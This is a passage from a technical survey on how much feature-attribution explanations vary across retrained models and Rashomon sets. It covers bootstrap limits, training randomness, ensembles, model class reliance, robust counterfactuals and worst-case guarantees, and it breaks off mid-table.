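Fresh samples are often unavailable, so testers use the bootstrap, which draws $n$ points with replacement from the $n$ they have. A resample omits a given point with probability $(1-1/n)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so it contains about 63% of the distinct points, some of them several times. Two resamples share about 40% of the original points ($0.63^2$), whereas two fresh samples from a large population share almost none.

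In least squares, the overlap does little harm because a repeated point gets more weight, and the spread across refits is about right. But a flexible network may learn little from seeing a point twice, so it effectively trains on a smaller dataset. This tends to exaggerate the instability, while the points that the refits share tend to keep them alike.

The bootstrap also varies the data around the existing fit rather than around the truth. If the analyst's 100 points happen to put feature 1 ahead by 2 instead of 0.5, only about 8% of resamples will put feature 2 first. No resample can contain anything the original data collection missed. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, point out that models trained on one dataset all inherit its arbitrary properties, such as a spurious correlation that another dataset might not have.

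Large subsamples drawn without replacement overlap even more. If each subsample contains a share $q$ of the data, the spread across refits is about $\sqrt{1/q-1}$ times what it would be with fresh samples of the full size. The factor is one half for 80% subsamples, so refitting on them shows only half of the real instability. It is one for random halves, which therefore give about the right spread.

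### One source of randomness at a time

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of the three sources of chance in training: the initial weights, the order of the data and the dropout masks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, they trained pools of 100 networks. Three pools each varied one source, and a fourth varied all three. They repeated this for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes before each update), which makes 80 pools and 8,000 networks.

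Three of the datasets are tables: ISOLET (617 acoustic features of spoken letters), a set of handwritten digits (64 features) and Waveform (21 features). For these they used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The other two, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, are image collections, and for these they used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network.

From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. These networks form an empirical version of a Rashomon set, the set of all models in a family that perform almost as well as the best one. They compared these networks in pairs, measuring the share of the top 5, 10, 20 or 25% of features that two explanations had in common. The explainers were the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes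 the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units in each.

They compared two explanations only if both networks predicted the same class. This filter is less strict than requiring every network to agree. If 50 of 100 networks classify an image as a cat and 50 as a dog, 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs still agree, so the image counts about half as much as one that all the networks classify the same way. At least two of the retained networks disagreed on up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, and typically on less than 20% of those in Fashion-MNIST.

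Apicella and colleagues plot the overlaps but give no table of values, so only the order of the conditions is clear from their text. On tabular data, networks usually agreed least on their top features when the initial weights changed, either alone or together with the data order and dropout masks. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout masks shared more of their top features. The pattern was similar for all four explainers. On image data, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed much less.

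Accuracy followed the same pattern. On ISOLET with a batch size of 32, its standard deviation was 1.6 percentage points with new initial weights, 1.2 with a new data order and 0.9 with new dropout masks. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.3 in all three cases. But keeping only the most accurate networks wouldn't have made the explanations of the images more alike, because the overlap hardly changed when Apicella and colleagues tightened the tolerance.

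Apicella and colleagues offer several possible reasons why images differ from tables. One is that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% covers about 307 values, than on a table, where it covers a handful. This can't be right as stated, because two random selections of 10% overlap by 10% on average, whether they contain 307 values or six. A larger selection only makes the overlap less variable. Another possibility is that convolutional networks learn similar low-level features from any starting point. The experiment can't test this, as they acknowledge, because it used one kind of network for all the tables and another for all the images.

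The design has two further limits. Every network in the data-order and dropout pools started from the same initial weights, and a different set might have produced more or less agreement. All the networks also trained on the same split of the data, so although the study ranks the sources of randomness in training, it doesn't show whether a new sample of data would matter more than any of them.

### From chest X-rays to language models

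Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, had already shown that networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can have clearly different explanations. They changed the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate, and explained the resulting models with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. To compare two models, they trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of the two it belonged to. If the classifier is right with frequency $M$, the pair's consistency is

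$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5| .$$

A consistency of 0 means perfect recognition, and 1 is no better than guessing. SHAP's average consistency was between 0 and 0.07 for single networks trained on handwritten digits and 0.33 for a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays. The average was 0.94 for a support vector machine (SVM) trained on the digits.

These numbers measure how easily a classifier can tell the explanations apart, not how much the explanations differ. Suppose one model always gives a certain background pixel a score of 0, the other always gives it 0.001, and all other scores are identical. A classifier could separate their explanations perfectly, so the consistency would be 0, but no reader would notice the difference. Watson and colleagues also show X-rays on which some of the differences are in clinically important areas, around the lungs and heart.

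The SVM's result is less reassuring than it looks, because SVM training, like least squares, has essentially one best solution. The seed and the order of the data should therefore hardly matter, but data from new patients could still change the result.

Some of the variation in explanations between retrained models could come from the explainer's own random draws. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separates this from the effect of retraining, using models of student success in four online courses. It compares five models trained with different seeds, then five runs of the explainer with different seeds on a fixed model. The importance scores varied far more between models than between runs.

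Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* by using LRP, which involves no random draws. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, using 200 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They then selected groups of models whose accuracies were close enough to count as equivalent, and explained two short news texts that all the models classified the same way.

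Across the selections of models, the correlation between explanations was 0.12 to 0.18 for one text and 0.34 to 0.47 for the other, where 1 would mean the explanations were identical. Using all 200 models gave 0.15 and 0.39, so differences in accuracy don't account for the low values. In one example, two models gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third gave most weight to nouns such as "parties" and "government". Two texts are too few to say how low the correlation typically is, but the gap between them shows that it depends heavily on the text.

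The result also depends on how much of the network the tester retrains. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models with models in which they trained only the final classification layers and froze the rest. The explanations of the partly frozen models varied much less. When each explanation was limited to its top seven words, those of 100 partly frozen models included only ten different words from a 51-word text, while those of the fully fine-tuned models included most of the text. Even full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained network every time. Repeating the pretraining too could make the explanations vary more, but it would take far more compute.

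They measure stability by correlating each explanation with the average explanation, which gives higher numbers than correlating explanations in pairs. If two explanations typically correlate at $r$, each correlates with the average of many at about $\sqrt r$. For the same models, a pairwise correlation of 0.15 thus becomes about 0.39, and 0.40 becomes about 0.63.

In these experiments, a single seed controls the initial weights of the classification layers, the order of the data and the dropout masks. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) also uses one seed for all three, and extends the design to English texts with 200 fine-tuned models for each dataset. Apicella and colleagues' ranking of the three sources may not carry over, because fine-tuning draws new initial weights only for the small part it adds to the pretrained network.

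### When more data helps

In the two-feature example, the disagreement between refits is sampling error, and more data reduces it. If the coefficients differ by $\delta$, the probability that a refit reverses their order is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\delta\sqrt{\frac{n(1-\rho)}{2\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ the number of points, $\rho$ the correlation and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With 100 points this is 36%. With 1,000 points it is 13%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.02%. Two analysts with separate samples of 10,000 would disagree about the order only about once in 2,500 cases.

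The amount of data needed grows quickly as the features become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.999 instead of 0.99, it takes 100,000 points to reduce reversals to 0.02%. If the two coefficients are equal, each will rank first in half the refits however much data is used, though the margin shrinks as data is added.

Chance in training could still affect explanations even with plenty of data, because a large network can often fit the same data in many ways. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a test on DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned with five seeds to recognise the sentiment of sentences. The ranking was unstable for 14.5% of word pairs after both one and three passes through the training data. The paper concludes that the instability is structural and comes from correlated words. But the extra passes reused the same sentences, so the test doesn't show whether fine-tuning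 on more sentences would help. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations did become more consistent across similarly accurate models as the training set grew.

The DistilBERT test also shows why adding noise to a network's weights is a poor substitute for retraining. In ten copies of the model with random noise in their weights, 88% of the word pairs were unstable. The noise moved the weights by around 0.02, compared with around 0.001 for fine-tuning.

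### Retraining after the data shift

A bank tells a rejected applicant that low income was the main reason. The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, but the bank has since retrained its model on newer data, and the new model relies mainly on credit history. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, study how to keep explanations from changing when a model is retrained on new data.

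Their theory limits the change in the gradient explanation in two steps. The model has weights $\theta_1$ after training on dataset $D_1$ and $\theta_2$ after further training on dataset $D_2$. Under some simplifying assumptions about the loss,

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L_x\, d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C .$$

Here $L_x$ measures how fast the old model's output can change with its input, and $d$ is the distance between the datasets after the best possible matching of their points. $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ that training adds to the loss to keep the weights small. In the proof, moving the data raises the loss of the old weights by at most $L_x d$. The penalty makes the loss rise steeply on every side of its new minimum, so weights whose loss is only slightly above that minimum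 must be close to it.

The other step bounds the change in the gradient by a multiple of the change in the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, this multiple grows with the size of the weights and with the curvature of the activation function, the function that each unit applies to its input. The theory therefore predicts that explanations will be more stable with stronger weight decay, smoother activation functions and smaller shifts.

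The distance $d$ compares only the inputs, not the outcomes. If the same kinds of people apply for loans but different ones now default, $d$ is zero, although the retrained model may be quite different. The constant $C$ must then cover the whole change, so it might not be small.

Meyer and colleagues tested the predictions on data about life expectancy, loans and income, using networks with five layers of 50 units. For life expectancy, they trained on the years before 2012 and then on all years. For the other two, they added random noise to the training data. On the life expectancy data, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.01 cut the average change in the gradient from 0.201 to 0.010 when they continued training from the old weights, and from 0.295 to 0.003 when they retrained from scratch. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, lowered the change less, from 0.122 to 0.070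 with continued training and from 0.150 to 0.076 with retraining.

Weight decay can bring explanations closer together without making their feature rankings more reliable. In the two-feature example with 100 points, adding a penalty of $\gamma = 0.01$ to the mean squared error roughly halves the difference between the coefficients in every refit and hardly affects their sum. The difference then varies about half as much between samples, but feature 2 still ranks first in 36% of them, because halving the difference doesn't change its sign. In Meyer and colleagues' networks, however, stronger weight decay and smoother activation functions also preserved more of the top five features on the loan data.

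The next table shows how stable explanations were under retraining from scratch with ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001. Each entry gives the average share of the top five features that stayed in the top five with the same sign, followed after the slash by the share of inputs for which all five did.

| Explainer | Life expectancy | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 61% / 3% | 55% / 1% | 85% / 38% |
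| SmoothGrad | 94% / 90% | 94% / 90% | 98% / 94% |
| LIME | 59% / 6% | 66% / 7% | 97% / 84% |
| SHAP | 61% / 5% | 70% / 9% | 84% / 32% |

The number after the slash is probably more relevant to an applicant who receives a list of five reasons. On the loan data, the gradient kept more than half of the reasons on average, but only 1% of the lists stayed intact. The income data have only six features, so any two lists of five must share at least four, which makes the high agreement there less impressive. SmoothGrad was by far the most stable explainer on all three datasets.

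Meyer and colleagues advise practitioners to use the smoothest softplus and the strongest weight decay that don't reduce accuracy, and to continue training from the old weights instead of starting again. In their experiments, lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data also kept the gradients closer together.

Several of these measures work by keeping the new model close to the old one, which isn't always desirable. Even when they retrained from scratch, Meyer and colleagues gave the new network the same initial weights as the old one. A bank that draws new initial weights would probably see larger changes. Models that share initial weights and train only briefly can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the data. In the gradient descent example, suppose every analyst starts with feature 2 ahead by 1, takes a fresh sample of 100 points and stops after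 100 steps. The spread of the difference falls from 1.41 to about 0.56, so the explanations look more stable. But about 77% of them rank feature 2 first, compared with 36% after full training.

### Averaging over several models

An ensemble trains several models and averages their predictions. For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a fixed fill-in value, the explanation of the averaged model is exactly the average of the separate explanations. Averaging over $K$ seeds therefore divides the variance from chance in training by $K$. If two single explanations correlate at $r$, the explanations of two separate ensembles correlate at

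$$\frac{K r}{1+(K-1)\,r} .$$

If the pairwise correlation is 0.15, as on one of Bogaert and colleagues' texts, using ten models raises it to 0.64 and using 51 raises it to 0.9. If the correlation starts at 0.40, 14 models are enough to reach 0.9. Training this many models is practical for CamemBERT, which takes about eight minutes to fine-tune, but not for every model. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a recruitment company whose models assess video interviews, and consider it impractical to train enough of them to capture the variation.

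In Watson and colleagues' experiments, ensembles helped only a little. On the digits, an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.22, while a single ResNet-18 scored 0. On the X-rays, an ensemble of three networks scored 0.34, while a single network scored 0.33. Because their score is sensitive to any detectable difference, it may not reflect a large reduction in the size of the differences.

Averaging over seeds does not reduce sampling error. In the two-feature example, all members of a least-squares ensemble would be identical, and feature 2 would still rank first in 36% of samples. Averaging over bootstrap samples barely helps, because the average is close to the original fit. Averaging the fits from ten fresh samples of 100 points reduces the reversals to about 13%, but a single fit to all 1,000 points achieves the same reduction.

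A more basic objection is that an ensemble replaces the model whose predictions needed explaining. Suppose model A computes 1.5 times the first thermometer's reading and model B computes 1.5 times the second's. Their predictions nearly always agree, and the average of their gradients is (0.75, 0.75). This explanation is correct if a company uses the average of the two models, but wrong if it uses model A alone. The explanation implies that a fault in the second thermometer would affect the output, but model A doesn't use that thermometer.

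A company that switches to the ensemble avoids the mismatch, but the ensemble will make different decisions from model A in some cases and costs more to run. The company also can't use the ensemble to explain decisions model A has already made.

Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an averaged explanation together with its standard deviation, or with the share of models that rank each feature near the top. For the two thermometers, each would rank first in half of the models. But models that use both thermometers almost equally could produce the same shares, so the shares would not reveal that every model ignores one of them. Showing a few individual explanations next to the average would reveal this.

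## Requiring an explanation to hold across all good models

Retraining shows which models a particular training procedure tends to produce. A stricter test covers the whole Rashomon set (every model in a family that performs almost as well as the best one), including models that no training run would reach. A claim about the features passes only if it is true of every model in the set.

The set takes its name from a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. For a family $\mathcal F$ of models, a loss $L$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the set is

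$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}L(g)+\epsilon\big\}.$$

The tester chooses the family (all linear models, for example) and the tolerance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance, since nobody knows the best model in the population. Ganesh and colleagues don't fix a family, and put two models in the same set if the models perform similarly on every chosen measure. Their rule compares pairs, so it doesn't always define a single set. For example, if the tolerance is one percentage point, model A can be within tolerance of B, and B of C, while A and C are two points apart.

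### The linear case

For linear models with squared loss, the whole set follows from a little algebra. In the two-feature example, the correct coefficients are $\beta^* = (1, 0.5)$. A model with coefficients $\beta$ makes an error equal to the noise minus $(\beta-\beta^*)^\top x$. The noise is independent of the features, so the cross term averages to zero and

$$L(\beta) = \sigma^2 + (\beta-\beta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\beta-\beta^*),$$

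where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. The Rashomon set contains every $\beta$ for which the second term is at most $\epsilon$. This is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more features.

Now take any weighted sum $a^\top\beta$, such as one coefficient or the difference between two. Substituting $u = \Sigma^{1/2}(\beta-\beta^*)$ turns the ellipse into a disc of radius $\sqrt\epsilon$, and $a^\top(\beta-\beta^*)$ becomes $(\Sigma^{-1/2}a)^\top u$. This is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma^{-1/2}a$, so the sum ranges over

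$$a^\top\beta^* \pm \sqrt{\epsilon\; a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}.$$

For a single coefficient, $a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a$ is the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) gives the same result for additive models, with the sample data in place of $\Sigma$.

In the example, that entry is $1/(1-0.99^2)\approx 50.3$. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first coefficient ranges over $1\pm1.59$. The best possible loss is 1, so the loss of each of these models is at most 5% higher. The table shows how small the tolerance must be for each claim to hold for every model in the set.

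| Claim | Quantity | Range at tolerance 0.05 | Holds below tolerance | Same, uncorrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output at (1, 1) is positive | $\beta_1+\beta_2$ | 1.28 to 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.125 |
| Feature 1 has a positive coefficient | $\beta_1$ | −0.59 to 2.59 | 0.020 | 1 |
| Feature 2 has a positive coefficient | $\beta_2$ | −1.09 to 2.09 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Feature 1 ranks above feature 2 | $\beta_1-\beta_2$ | −2.66 to 3.66 | 0.00125 | 0.125 |

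With uncorrelated features, a tolerance of 0.05 is small enough to determine the order of the features. With a correlation of 0.99, the tolerance has to be a hundred times smaller than in the uncorrelated case. A model that uses only the first thermometer, with coefficients (1.5, 0), adds 0.005 to the loss, and one that uses only the second, with coefficients (0, 1.5), adds 0.02. Even a model with coefficients (−0.5, 2), which lowers its output when the first reading rises, adds only 0.045.

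More data doesn't narrow these ranges, because the sample size doesn't appear in the formula. With 10,000 data points, least squares estimates the difference between the coefficients with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The difference in the model (−0.5, 2) is about 21 standard deviations from the true one, so retraining would never produce this model, but it stays in the Rashomon set. Retraining can also produce models outside the set, since about 8% of fits to 100 points have a loss more than 0.05 above the best.

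### The range of a feature's importance

Fisher and colleagues apply the idea to a feature's importance for accuracy. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its expected loss after scrambling that feature across the data, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. It doesn't depend on the algorithm an analyst uses to choose a model from the family.

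In the two-feature example, the best model has a reliance of 3 on feature 1 and 1.5 on feature 2. At a tolerance of 0.05, reliance ranges from about 1 to 13.6 for feature 1 and about 1 to 9.2 for feature 2. The highest values come from models that give the two features large coefficients of opposite sign. The features' contributions largely cancel on real data, but scrambling one feature stops them from cancelling.

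The test can still be informative when the ranges are this wide. Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among records that agree on the other features. For feature 1 this range is about 1 to 1.10, so every good model relies only slightly on information from the first thermometer that the second lacks.

Fisher and colleagues used the original version to study COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they took a flexible family of kernel regression models and kept those that predicted its scores almost as well as their reference model, with a tolerance of about 10% of the loss. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and the severity of the charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, so every good model relied more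 on age, prior offences and charge severity than on race and sex. Applying this result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the family contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

Accounting for sampling error with bootstrapping widened the two COMPAS ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly. In simulations with linear models, Fisher and colleagues' intervals were typically two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals. They still covered the true reliance when the real relationship was moderately curved, while the ordinary intervals began to fail. Both types of interval failed when the curvature was stronger.

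### Keeping the rankings that all good models share

Laberge and colleagues report only statements that are true for every good model. They first discard any feature whose score is positive in some models and negative in others. They then rank one feature above another only if it is at least as important in every model. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

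They illustrate the method with five networks trained on artificial data in which features 1 and 2 have symmetric roles. Four networks rank feature 2 first and one ranks feature 1 first, so averaging puts feature 2 ahead. But the network that ranks feature 1 first has the second-lowest test error of the five. The partial order does not rank features 1 and 2 against each other, but it places both above feature 3, as all five networks do.

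A majority vote would give more rankings, but they could form a cycle. Suppose three models rank three features A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Unanimous rankings can't contradict each other in this way. Laberge and colleagues also defend unanimity on principle, arguing that if every model within the tolerance really performs satisfactorily, one that disagrees is enough to call a claim into question, even if 999 others support it.

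On a dataset of house prices, Laberge and colleagues allowed additive models an extra error of 200 dollars. For the cheapest house, the best model gave the missing garage a clearly negative score, but the models in the set disagreed about the sign, so the garage was dropped from the explanation. Poor overall quality and a small first floor remained the most important reasons for the low price. Before fitting the models, the researchers had kept only one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55. This makes agreement easier, and the test therefore included no pair like the two thermometers.

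Laberge and colleagues also fitted kernel models to COMPAS scores and compared a 22-year-old Black defendant who had a high score with a 54-year-old white defendant who had a lower score and a longer criminal record, both men. In the best model, race had a positive attribution for the gap between their scores. Among models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, some gave race a negative attribution, but age was the most important reason for the gap in all of them. Laberge and colleagues caution that their models used seven features while COMPAS uses 137, so they can conclude little for certain about COMPAS itself.

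For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that averages at least a certain number of them. In their income example, the error tolerance requires at least 798 trees. Any two such forests share at least 596 trees, so their explanations are bound to be similar. They call this set a conservative estimate of the Rashomon set because it contains only good forests. But it leaves out other good forests, which makes unanimity easier, so claims based on it are less cautious than claims about the full set. In one woman's case, gender had almost no importance in any of these forests, and they suggest that a company could use such a result in court. The result would not rule out a good forest, built from other trees, that does use gender.

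### Averaging over resampled sets

The Rashomon set can change when the data change. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, computed it for 500 bootstrap samples of a dataset with 124 observations, and its size ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.10 to 0.33, where 0 means unimportant, so some good models didn't need the feature. In another sample, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model needed it.

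Their remedy is to average over the samples. Let $\mathcal R_b$ be the Rashomon set of bootstrap sample $b$, and $\phi_j(f)$ the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. For each value $k$ they compute

$$\mathbb E_b\left[\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\ \phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal R_b|}\right],$$

the average share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most $k$. The result is a full distribution and not just a range. Donnelly and colleagues used it to look for genes that predict the amount of HIV in patients' cells, and it pointed to a gene that researchers had not previously studied in connection with HIV.

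Each bootstrap sample has the same total weight, so a model in a set of ten counts a thousand times as much as one in a set of ten thousand. The shares also aren't probabilities that an explanation is correct. In the two-feature example, feature 2 ranks first in about 40% of the ellipse at a tolerance of 0.05, and this share stays near 40% with unlimited data, even though feature 1 has the larger true coefficient.

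### Choosing the family and the tolerance

Restricting the model family can make good models appear to agree on which features matter most. Suppose an analyst who wants very simple models allows only linear models that use one feature. The best one uses feature 1, and the best model with feature 2 alone has a loss about 0.015 higher. At any tolerance below 0.015, every good model in this family ranks feature 1 first and gives feature 2 no importance. If all linear models are allowed, good models can rank the two features in either order once the tolerance exceeds 0.00125.

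Some restrictions are easy to justify. An analyst who knows that a higher reading on either thermometer can't lower the true quantity can exclude models with negative coefficients from the family. At a tolerance of 0.05, the first coefficient then ranges from 0 to about 1.71, instead of from −0.59 to 2.59. The assumption fixes both signs but leaves the order of the coefficients undetermined.

A simpler model family can produce more disagreement than a more flexible one. On the house prices, Laberge and colleagues compared additive models built from straight, quadratic and cubic pieces, and counted how many claims still held across all good models as the tolerance rose. The simplest family lost claims fastest. They suspect this is because its best model fitted worse, so the same extra error admitted worse models.

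They choose the tolerance partly by looking for an "elbow" in the curve of surviving claims, so that a slightly larger tolerance would not overturn many of them, but they concede that nobody knows what a good value is. One alternative is to make the set large enough to contain the best model in the population with a given probability. In the two-feature example, a tolerance of about $6/n$ does this with 95% probability, where $n$ is the number of data points. With 100 points, the tolerance is 0.06 and the order is far from settled. With about 4,800 points, it is 0.00125 and the order is settled if the fitted coefficients are close to the true ones. A set chosen this way is a confidence region, so it shrinks with more data. A fixed tolerance instead covers the models an organisation would be willing to use, even if the data show they are slightly worse.

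Software can list the entire Rashomon set for some simple model families, such as sparse decision trees, sparse additive models and sparse scoring systems, which add up points for a few features (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Allocation Multiplicity*). For neural networks, researchers can only collect examples from the set, for instance by retraining with new seeds (as Apicella and colleagues did), adding noise to the weights, or searching for models that behave differently. Fisher and colleagues describe computing the exact range for networks as an open problem, because even finding the lowest loss is unsolved.

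The highest importance in a sample can't exceed the highest in the full set, so a sampled range is normally too narrow, sometimes by a large margin. Suppose a set is an ellipsoid with 1,000 parameters, and a tester can draw models from it uniformly. A typical draw lies only about 3% of the way from the centre to the edge in any given direction, and the range over 100 draws would cover about 8% of the true range. Real networks have many more parameters and sets with less regular shapes, so testers can't use this calculation to correct a sampled range. A deliberate search for extreme models does better, but it may still miss the true limits.

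### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as a higher income that would get a loan approved. It is no use to the applicant if the bank replaces its model and the new one refuses the loan even at the higher income. Researchers have therefore looked for counterfactuals that work for a set of models.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, use the ellipsoid for this. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the fitted coefficients $\hat\theta$, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to input $x$ is

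$$\hat\theta^\top x - \sqrt{2\epsilon\; x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

They look for the smallest change to the input that raises this lowest score above the threshold. For squared loss, $H = 2\Sigma$ and the formula matches the earlier one. For other losses the ellipsoid is an approximation, and for networks it covers only the weights of the last layer. The $H$ printed in the paper also omits the division by the number of data points that an average loss requires. Used as printed, it would make the ellipsoid far too small for large datasets, though Turbal and colleagues' tuning of $\epsilon$ in their experiments may compensate.

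The two thermometers show why the choice of set matters. Suppose both readings are 0.5, so the correct model outputs 0.75, and the decision is "yes" above 1.2. Both readings must rise to 0.80 for the correct model to reach the threshold, and to 0.94 for all linear models within the tolerance of 0.05 to reach it. Raising only the first reading to 0.95 would bring the correct model to the threshold, but some good models would then output as little as 0.47. No rise in the first reading alone brings them all to the threshold. Although the good models differ completely in which thermometer matters, a large enough rise in both readings reverses the decision in all of them.

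An older method, published by Upadhyay and colleagues in 2021, requires the counterfactual to survive any change in the weights up to a fixed size. It is called ROAR but is unrelated to the masking test. If each coefficient can change by at most 0.1, raising only the first reading to 1.11 passes. But this bound excludes the model (0, 1.5), which is nearly as accurate as the best model and would still predict no. Widening the bound to 1 would include it, but would also include (0, −0.5), whose loss is almost five times the minimum. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on the loss here. Raising both coefficients by 0.1 increases the loss about 200 times as much as raising one and lowering the other.

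Hamman and colleagues (2023) instead consider models whose outputs are similar, even if their weights differ a lot. For linear models with squared loss, this set is the same as the Rashomon set, because $(\beta-\beta^*)^\top\Sigma(\beta-\beta^*)$ is also the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. In classification the two sets can be quite different, because two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. Hamman and colleagues' guarantee is also probabilistic, so it doesn't cover every model in the set.

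Turbal and colleagues compared these methods on small networks. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that worked for every model in three test sets: networks retrained with new seeds, copies with random noise in the weights, and copies with weights chosen by an adversarial search.

| Data | Method | Retrained | Random noise | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit) | ElliCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
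| | Small output changes (Hamman) | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| German credit | ElliCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Small output changes (Hamman) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Diabetes | ElliCE | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | Bounded weight changes (Upadhyay) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Small output changes (Hamman) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On the FICO data, most of Hamman and colleagues' counterfactuals survived retraining, but almost none survived the other two tests. A retraining test alone would have made them look fairly safe. However, ElliCE's own developers ran the comparison, and ElliCE did better partly because it requires larger changes. In the adversarial test on FICO, its counterfactuals were 5.06 from the original input on average, compared with 2.77 for Hamman and colleagues' method. An applicant may prefer a smaller change that will probably work to a much larger one that works for every model.

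### What disagreement says about an explanation

Researchers disagree about how to interpret conflicting explanations from equally good models. Laberge and colleagues take the strictest view, withholding a claim if even one good model disagrees with it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that scientists who each rely on one model can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Ganesh and colleagues stress the consequences for individuals, because the advice a rejected applicant receives, and whether they can follow it, may depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

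Fisher and colleagues treat the disagreement among good models as information, and intend the range of importance to describe the prediction problem itself rather than one analyst's choices. Turbal and colleagues similarly regard having many good models as a source of uncertainty to plan for rather than a flaw to remove. Jain and colleagues reject the word "arbitrary" for choosing one good model, since any model in the set serves the decision-maker's purpose. They still think the choice can be unfair for other reasons, such as when many organisations use the same model.

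Much of this dispute depends on whether the explanation is for an engineer or a scientist, a distinction drawn by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The existence of the model (0, 1.5) changes nothing for an engineer inspecting (1.5, 0), but it gives a scientist reason to doubt that the first thermometer is the one that matters for predicting the outcome.

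## What can be guaranteed, and for which changes

A claim that holds for every model in a Rashomon set allows no exceptions, whereas guarantees about changes to the input can be just as strict or can allow a few. Suppose a tester changes an input 150 times and the prediction stays the same after 145 of the changes. By itself, the observed average of 97% describes only those 150 changes. If the tester drew them at random from a known distribution, the result also supports a probabilistic guarantee, which covers most of the changes the distribution can produce, including untested ones. A worst-case guarantee covers every change in a stated set and requires a proof or a check of the whole set.

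Much of the work on guarantees treats an explanation as a set of selected features instead of a list of scores. What has to stay the same is then the model's prediction, not the explanation. (Lin and colleagues' limits on how far SHAP scores can move are an exception.)

### Proving that a few features are enough

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, build explanations with a worst-case guarantee. Each explanation is a set $S$ of features. As long as these keep their exact values, the predicted class stays the same however the other features vary within $\epsilon$ of theirs:

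$$\text{class}(x')=\text{class}(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S.$$

The set of all features always qualifies, so the aim is to find a small one. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

The two-feature model from earlier, $x_1+0.5x_2$, shows how much $\epsilon$ matters. It outputs 1.5 at (1, 1), and its decision is "yes" above 1.2, so the output has to fall by 0.3 to change the decision. Varying feature 1 can lower the output by up to $\epsilon$, and varying feature 2 can lower it by up to $0.5\epsilon$.

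| $\epsilon$ | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | the empty set |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | feature 1 alone, or feature 2 alone |
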